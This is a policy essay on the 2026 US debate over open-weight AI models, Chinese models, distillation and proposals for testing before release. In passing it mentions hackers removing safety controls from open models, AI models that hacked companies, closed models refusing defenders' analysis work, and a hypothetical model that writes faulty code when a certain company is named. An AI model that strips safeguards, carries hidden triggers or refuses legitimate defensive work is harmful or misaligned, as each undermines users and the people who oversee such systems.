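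K3 helped Sacks's case because it made the June restraints look damaging. The government had delayed or withdrawn the best American products, and a few weeks later customers could buy something comparable from Beijing. But officials could also conclude that China was catching up by theft and needed to be stopped. Gordon predicted both reactions the day K3 launched.

### The letters of 22 and 24 July

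American companies were also divided. According to the *Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in pressing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies, which were preparing to go public, would win over the White House and secure their lead in the market. The executives organised a response by private message, phone and video call.

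Start-ups were the first to write to the administration, in a letter the Little Tech Association sent on 22 July, the day of Kratsios's accusation. The 179 signatories opposed any ban or strict limits on foreign models and warned that losing access would "function as a tax on intelligence". Many of these companies build their products on Chinese models and could not afford to use the leading closed models at the same volume. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies.

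The larger companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published their letter two days later, asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. Greenberg counted 25 initial signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google then publicly praised the letter, and both companies had signed by the end of the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Amazon, whose researchers had found the way around Fable's safeguards, is on the longer list that Microsoft hosts. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot revoke or update open weights after release.

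Axios observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position, since a chipmaker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their own. OpenAI fits this pattern only partly. It signed the letter but, according to the *Times*, also sought limits on Chinese models. It could do both because the letter concerned open weights in general, and most of OpenAI's income comes from closed models. OpenAI told the *Times* that both kinds of model had a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mainly about money and market power.

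Jensen Huang of Nvidia became the public face of the opposition to restrictions. On 24 July he defended open models in his first post on X, and he told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese ones. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes using open models to defend computer systems. It began with more than 25 companies and grew to over 230.

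Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. When Willison (2026) wrote about the release that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most at Moonshot's own price.

### The retreat and the exemption for open models

The administration backed away within days. The *Times* attributed the change to the outcry from Silicon Valley and reported that officials would focus on making American models more competitive. Officials also had a diplomatic reason to wait, because Trump was due to receive the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September. People in the industry expected no hard measures before then.

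Some Republicans wanted more. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick that American customers were moving to Chinese models as a "good enough" substitute. In the letter, which his office published, he also said military contractors were using Cursor, a coding tool based on Kimi, to write software for the Pentagon.

On 4 August, officials met staff from the leading AI companies at the White House to go through the testing framework that the June order had called for. News outlets then reported that open models would be exempt, but they described the exemption differently:

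- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, described an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported for Politico that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, without limiting this to American ones.
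- Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times was explicit about China. Officials had told the companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing.

It remains unclear whether officials promised to leave Chinese models alone or simply wrote a procedure for American ones. Outsiders could not check because the administration had not released the text by the time of these reports. The difference probably matters little in practice. By Ramkumar's account, the framework asks companies to submit only American closed models that are among the best at cyber operations, so Chinese open models would fall outside it even without an exemption. A voluntary scheme also could not have compelled Moonshot to take part, and CAISI had already tested K3 without one.

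Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. Participation is voluntary, but executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky if safety problems emerged later. CEPA pointed out that American allies could not see the tests or know whether the criteria would change.

Under the exemption, a company is under pressure to show the government its strongest model before release if it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can fix or withdraw it, but not if it publishes the weights, which it can never take back. In August this had little practical effect, because the open models that testers had examined were well behind the best closed ones at hacking. It will matter more if an open model catches up, since the exemption, as reporters described it, depends on how a developer releases a model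 and not on what the model can do.

Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models but had so far failed to get them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach at a security conference in Las Vegas, saying formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Bessent's alternative was an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. AI companies would have had a large say in its safety reviews.

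Democrats pressed for more public testing. In a 13 August letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI's work on Chinese models, Representative Ro Khanna cited the joint evaluation of K3 and objected that the government no longer published results on how these models manipulate content (Khanna 2026).

### September to December

In the autumn, Congress and the agencies took smaller steps on Chinese AI. On 1 September, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican. According to his office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify obstacles to the adoption of American open models and work with start-ups to remove them. The department would also assess the leading models from foreign adversaries for security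 risks, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones. The summary mentions no ban. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Their advisory imposed no penalties. In 2025 officials had abandoned a proposed advisory on the dangers of Chinese laboratories. Also in September 2026, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

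Also in September, Trump signed an accord on AI regulation with the heads of the leading AI companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The accord relied largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but left room for regulation later, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

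With no federal penalty for distillation, Anthropic tried to make it harder. In October it stopped users from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and it strengthened the separation between its models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes these changes and notes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. American demand also held up, and the three most-used models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese.

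The government was more willing to act on chips. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres abroad, a practice similar to the one Kratsios had alleged in Thailand. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including the data-centre operator Megaspeed, which US investigators had suspected of smuggling chips to China. These steps, described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), restrict the computing power that Chinese laboratories can use to train their next models but do not affect the weights they have already published.

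They also came amid a scandal that damaged Huang, the best-known defender of open models. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. Reuters linked the affair to renewed calls in Washington for a harder line on China. Democrats promised to investigate once they take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

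In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to embarrass companies into avoiding Chinese models, without a ban that might anger the industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

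Disclosure works only if companies know which models they are running. On 20 November, the House committees investigating Chinese AI reported that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to trace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A firm that buys a product from another company may not know that it contains a Chinese model.

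Software companies tried to protect their access to open-weight models before the new Congress arrives. On 2 December, Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had asked lawmakers to keep them available, citing lower costs for firms in many industries (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Reuters found in November that the administration had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

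## The case for leaving publication free

People who want developers to stay free to publish model weights give four main reasons: competition, liberty, security and national advantage. Most of them use all four, but each reason rests on its own premises. The closest they have to a shared statement is the industry letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Little Tech Association's letter, which start-ups sent to the administration two days earlier, is more explicit about Chinese models. Many signatories of both letters have money at stake, but some people in think tanks and some critics of the large technology companies also defend their arguments.

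### Competition

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. If all such models stay closed, everyone else has to rent from a handful of companies that can change their prices and terms. The July signatories argue that published weights would let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without "paying frontier-model prices for every task", and save the most expensive models for problems that need them. They expect the resulting competition to extend to cloud services, chips and applications.

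Open weights benefit start-ups largely by making it easier to leave a supplier. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), the Little Tech founders wrote that open weights let them switch models, or run one on a customer's own machines, even if a platform changes its prices or direction. The group, which is lobbying to keep open-weight models available, cited a survey of founders connected to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which almost half of the responding companies ran most of their live products on such models.

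Frank argues that applications created nearly all of the economic value in the internet era and that AI will follow the same pattern. On this view, the country should care most about firms that build on models, and the price of those models matters to them. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. Frank also mentions a founder whose monthly AI bill fell from $800 to nothing. Few companies will save that much, because they still have to pay for the computers that run a free model.

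Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points to uses that closed services handle badly. A drone or a car may not be able to wait a few tens of milliseconds for a response from a distant data centre, and a model on board keeps working when the connection fails. Brookings also expects more variety in harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and instructions for a particular job, because anyone can build one around an open model. Outside firms also build harnesses around closed models through paid access, so the main benefits of open weights there are lower cost and more control.

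The competition argument depends on someone continuing to pay to train models and then giving them away. Brookings acknowledges that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, and offers Linux and Android as imperfect precedents for making money from open systems. The July signatories ask the government to help by giving start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and by investing in shared datasets and testing tools.

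### Liberty

A language model is a general tool, so a rule against publishing one affects many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Defenders of publication therefore want the government to carry the burden of proof. Exame reports that the Little Tech founders' first principle is that Americans may publish weights unless officials show that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Aaron Ginn, who runs the data-centre company HydraHost, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America can’t afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026) that nobody should need federal permission to publish weights, or face indefinite liability for what strangers build with them. He accepts some rules, though, including openness about serious security incidents and action against rogue deployments in restricted countries.

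The June recall of Anthropic's models gave this argument a concrete example. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, notes that the recall took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, and concludes that Washington had in effect found a kill switch. Ginn says governments and armies want critical systems that run without anyone else's permission, and that only open models can provide this.

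Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, that concentrated control of AI is the main danger. He asks readers to imagine that one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases regardless of the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he writes, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and the relation between citizens and the state. On this view, safety comes from many people holding similar power, so entrusting the strongest systems to a few institutions, even careful ones, makes everyone else less safe.

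The thought experiment works where people with equal tools can check one another, as opposing sides do in court before a judge. Someone who releases a pathogen faces no such opponent, and giving every neighbour the same model would not undo the harm. Zuckerberg treats biological risk separately. He proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of cures, and says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. But by then a developer could not withdraw the weights it had already published.

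*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports two different objections to Zuckerberg's essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but said that if everyone used systems Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

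### Security

The July signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run themselves. Brookings and Zuckerberg both cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, where Claude Opus and Fable refused to do much of the analysis of the attack and staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The incident shows that a closed model's refusals can hurt the victim of an attack, but publication is not the only possible remedy. A closed developer can also loosen its safeguards for defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected organisations.

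The R Street Institute replies that such arrangements control access to one model but cannot stop others from gaining the same ability. It reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older, freely available models together. The firms already knew that the software contained serious flaws, which made their search easier than Anthropic's. The finding helps attackers as much as defenders. R Street itself mentions hackers on Russian-language sites discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls, and lists tampering and uncertain origins among the problems of open systems.

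Frank argues that written information is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and a way past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Frank wants Congress to tighten physical controls directly, because closed models can give much of the same written help and foreign open models will remain available.

The signatories also deny that closed models are safe by default, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A market with only a few such models has single points of failure. Brookings makes the related claim that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them, though it calls the complaint that they lack guardrails "a fair critique".

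### The comparison with open-source software

Much of this case depends on a comparison with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. The July signatories begin with the programmers who challenged closed development in the 1980s and say that their successors' software now supports most of the internet. R Street Institute adds that Linux, an open-source operating system, runs more than 96 per cent of the million busiest servers and all of the 500 fastest supercomputers. The argument is that publishing code produced widely used and trusted systems, so publishing weights should do the same for AI.

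The comparison with open-source code works well for competition and liberty. Like the code, published weights save newcomers the cost of starting from scratch. Users can adapt their copies and keep them if the supplier raises prices or closes. Other firms can build businesses on the weights, and many companies already compete to host the same open model.

The comparison with open-source software works much less well for security, where the signatories want to show that openness lets more people find and fix faults. Heartbleed, a flaw announced in 2014, shows the difference. It was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts web traffic and one of R Street's own examples of success. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned whatever came next in its memory, which could include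 passwords. The faulty code was public for about two years before anyone reported it. But once someone had noticed, programmers could identify the missing check and add it in a few lines, and anyone could read the new code to confirm that it worked.

Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its weights. Suppose a model writes faulty code whenever a request mentions a certain company. No single number among its billions is the mistake, so auditors have to try inputs and watch what comes out, and they cannot try them all. Published weights do help, because outside researchers can study the model's internal activity and run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission. But having many testers is a weaker check than having many readers. Repairs are also less certain, because retraining shifts a large share of the model's numbers and may change behaviour that nobody meant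 to touch.

Weights are also not quite equivalent to source code, since most developers withhold the data and program used to train the model. People who fine-tune a model mostly produce separate copies rather than sending improvements back to one shared version, as programmers can with Linux.

The most serious difference is who gets hurt. A flaw in Linux endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the corrected version. Zuckerberg relies on this when he writes that open systems are more secure partly because users can easily upgrade. A model that is good at planning attacks endangers other people, and an attacker with a useful copy has no reason to replace it with a safer one. The July signatories concede part of this. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they propose strengthening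 defenders rather than prohibiting publication. *Beyond the Binary* also describes the dispute as a new round of the old one between open and proprietary software, but argues that the stakes are now much higher and that what developers release should depend on demonstrated safety, not precedent.

### National advantage

Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a leading model, and many cannot afford to rely on closed ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that they will build on open models whatever Washington does, so American restrictions would mainly push them towards Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Just Security cautions that downloads are not the same as products or revenue.

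According to Ginn, a government that adopts a Chinese model gives China influence by creating demand for Chinese tools, then for Chinese technical standards, and eventually for Chinese hardware. Zuckerberg, who supports export controls on chips, thinks even a two-month lead is very valuable and that delaying American releases by a month could lose it.

This argument partly conflicts with the one about competition. If a founder can easily replace one open model with another, a Chinese lead in downloads gives Beijing little lasting power. But if Chinese models do tie their users to Chinese tools and hardware, open weights offer less independence than the start-ups hope. The argument is also stronger against broad restrictions than narrow ones. Requiring a licence for every open model would drive many foreign developers to Chinese suppliers, while a rule that held back only a few of the most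 dangerous models would still leave them plenty of American ones.

### Where the defenders split

The first three arguments apply to any open-weight model. A hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines can use either Kimi or Llama. The national advantage argument applies only to American models, and anyone who relies mainly on it has a reason to support limits on Chinese ones.

According to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, the Little Tech founders hold that American leadership requires excellent American open models and continued access to those available elsewhere. They would accept stricter federal requirements for models controlled from adversary countries when these run in government systems or critical infrastructure, as long as hosting or fine-tuning such a model in the United States did not by itself trigger the requirements.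 Since models are easy to copy across borders, they want officials to concentrate on measures they can observe and enforce. The ease of copying is a good argument against banning downloads, but it also leads others to want checks before a model's first release.

Zuckerberg and Brookings also oppose restricting foreign models. Brookings compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. It argues that those tariffs left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers grew in other countries. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came closer to defending only American models. Exame reports that he affirmed the government's support for open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable.

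The July letter never mentions China and warns only that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", so companies that disagree about Kimi could all sign it. Four days after the letter appeared, Forlini (2026) asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether the companies' support for access to Chinese models was genuine.

The letter's signatories and Zuckerberg also differ on distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The signatories describe it as an ordinary technique, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called their defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter. Zuckerberg goes further and defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Under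 that principle, it is hard to see what would be wrong with Moonshot learning from Fable's answers, unless it broke Anthropic's terms or used chips it was not allowed to have.

### Meta's changing position

Meta did more than any other American company to make open weights a political cause, though it has since become more selective about releasing them. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg predicted that open AI models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken closed operating systems. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that he said Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard, and that Apple's restrictions on Meta's products were a major reason he wanted a platform no rival could control.

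A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before the company added safeguards. In an interview quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave biological risk as a particular reason for concern. Safety may not have been the only motive. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* described the closed release as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

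Meta returned to publishing weights in August, when customers were complaining about the cost of closed models. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta trained them by distilling its own larger model. In an essay the same day, Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models". In an interview covered by The Next Web in *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories that never release the advanced models they train, but said that Meta did not open everything either.

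In October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open weights, and checked it against release criteria from its own safety framework. In his essay, Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve such criteria and to review whether each release meets them. Meta still opposes restrictions on open models and defends the developer's right to decide whether to publish, but it now tests its own models before publishing them and has held one back.

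## The case for testing capable models before release

Meta now checks its largest models against its own criteria before it publishes them. Others want the law to require such a check and someone outside the company to judge the result. The best-known advocate of this proposal is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model. He applied the idea to open weights in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter.

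### Why test before release

Developers cannot recall published weights, and nobody in the dispute denies this. A mistaken release therefore cannot be undone, so testers have to catch the mistake before the weights are published.

Testers also have to measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, since users can remove these from a downloaded copy. A tester who asks an open model for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal has learned little about what the model will do after someone retrains it.

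Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot watch for misuse. AI laboratories know from their usage data that people already try to use closed models for attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Developers of closed models can learn from these attempts which safeguards are weak, while developers of open-weight models usually hear about misuse from someone else, perhaps only after an attack.

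This would matter less if defenders could always repair damage faster than attackers cause it. With software they often can, since whoever finds a flaw can write a fix and send it to every user. Amodei fears that biology is different because a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) adds that a released pathogen replicates, spreads and evolves, so a small breach can grow without further effort by the attacker.

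Amodei concludes that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests before release. He thinks testing should also settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones, and whether developers can reduce the extra risk.

The biological step is the most important part of this argument and the least certain. It depends on the necessary materials being easy to get, but Frank thinks getting them is one of the main obstacles. If Frank is right, a model that explains a procedure well adds little danger. When the danger is uncertain, defenders of publication want officials to prove it before restricting a model, while Amodei wants developers of the strongest models to show that release is safe, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

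### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Responding to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

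He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Open weights raise only this second risk.

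Amodei asked for three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips. He expects this to hold back Chinese models that American law cannot reach.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
- It should require tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

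Only the testing requirement would affect an American company that trains its own model on lawfully bought chips and publishes the weights. Critics of the other two measures argue, according to The Decoder, that chip controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for complaining about distillation after it built a library of pirated books and paid authors a large settlement over it.

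Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Defenders of open weights cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where an open model helped the victim analyse the attack. Amodei gives the example of a virus, where a defender with an equally good model would still need years to make and distribute a vaccine. Broad access could help defenders more in cybersecurity and attackers more in biology, which is a reason to test for each danger separately.

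### What Anthropic wants the law to require

Anthropic initially supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, rather than mandatory tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei explains that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear for anyone to write good rules. He changed his mind as models improved, above all after Mythos, and now wants AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, and the government could block or reverse a release.

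In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is specific to open weights, but the testing principle would apply to an open model that was capable enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or licensed organisations would run the tests, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

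Two other proposals in Amodei's essay could matter as much to open developers. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable for harms caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the AI rules. A court would then have to decide what reasonable care means for a company that cannot see or stop what strangers do with its model. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A closed developer can withdraw its service from a state whose rules it dislikes, but an open developer cannot keep published model weights out of one state. Zvi supports both ideas but doubts that the tests will have much effect, since the major laboratories already test their models before release.

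### OpenAI's national framework

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing unit, more money, staff and authority, and then to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

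The plan has no separate provisions for open weights. In July a company spokesperson told Axios that open source is part of "democratizing access" but belongs within a national framework. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the company had not explained how that would work. The spokesperson also said that Chinese progress in open models was "not an argument against openness". Later that month Sam Altman told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before release, though the "right version matters a lot", according to their notes in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

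OpenAI's version would do little about the fact that open weights cannot be recalled once published. A developer could receive an alarming test result, disclose it as the plan requires, and publish the weights anyway. Public criticism after release might push a closed developer to withdraw its model, but it would come too late to stop copies of an open one from spreading.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies further gaps. OpenAI does not define "severe risk", on which several duties depend. The field has no agreed method for measuring loss of control, and even tests of cyber and biological abilities lack a common standard. Developers may release once the deadline passes, so the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's ability to keep up, which its small budget limits.

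### Which models the tests would cover

Amodei was pleased that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one of these proposals in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and formal rules would follow once the tests worked well. Fortune (2026) reports that he would include representatives of the open-source community on the board. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* adds that the body would cover American and foreign models, both open and closed.

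Members of Congress have also limited their bills to the strongest models or largest developers. One example is Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, as described by the law firm King & Spalding. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bipartisan US House bill, concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

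| Proposal | Who or what it covers | What the review can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use |
| OpenAI's framework | The most capable frontier models, with no threshold set | Recommend changes |
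| Hassabis's standards body | Models that reach set scores on capability tests | Advise at first, with binding rules possible later |
| Secure AI Act | Models defined by what they can do, whatever their computing power | Give the government access and developers voluntary guidance |
| Frontier Act | Very large frontier developers | Let licensed assessors judge how the developer manages risk |

Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell below Biden's threshold but would have crossed Anthropic's. A university that trained a model of the same size would be exempt because it would not meet the spending or revenue test.

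The financial test protects small developers, but a model's danger does not depend on its maker's finances. Amodei stresses that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a small company might build a dangerous model without crossing either threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold would cover dangerous models from small companies, but someone would have to run a quick test on many models to find out which ones needed the full examination.

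A threshold that moves with the frontier creates another problem. In a post on X in August, Amodei supported testing open models "when they get closer to the frontier", which he understood to be the Trump administration's plan, although reporters had described an exemption for open models. If only models near the frontier need tests, an open model could reach a level that alarmed officials a year earlier and still be exempt, because the best closed models would have improved since then. This is reasonable for software flaws if defenders have used the year to fix them, but much less so for biological weapons, since a year-old model would be as useful to an attacker as it was when new.

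### Why a neutral rule can bear harder on open models

Suppose that two models could give a novice the same dangerous help with a virus if their safeguards were removed. One developer keeps its model closed, filters requests and watches for suspicious accounts. The other wants to publish its model's weights, which would let users remove the safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if independent evaluators found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The closed model could pass this test if its filters were good, but the open-weight model would probably fail.

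A closed developer can correct mistakes after release, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable a new filter. An open developer can't reliably do this, so it has to search for weaknesses longer before release and leave a wider margin for error. OpenAI wants the rules to protect "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a model, learns from how people use it and improves it. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they had changed enough. Iterative deployment suits closed models better, because the first version of an open model stays in circulation.

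Anthropic wrote some of its proposed duties with closed models in mind. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and in extreme cases the agency could require limits on access to models already in use. The developer of an open-weight model has few ways to discover such incidents and cannot limit access to copies that other people run. An agency that cannot intervene after release also has good reason to be stricter beforehand.

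Supporters of testing can answer that if open release is more dangerous, a fair rule should stop more open models. That is true to the extent that the tests measure real danger, but if the tests are crude, the errors will hurt open developers most. If a closed model wrongly fails, its developer can add a filter and try again, while an open developer has to remove the ability from the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed only a small part of its cyber ability. Amodei hopes new methods will help, and cites research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" for making open models safer. Developers could also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. It waited only 11 days, but a longer interval would give testers time to find problems while the developer could still fix them.

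### The charge of regulatory capture

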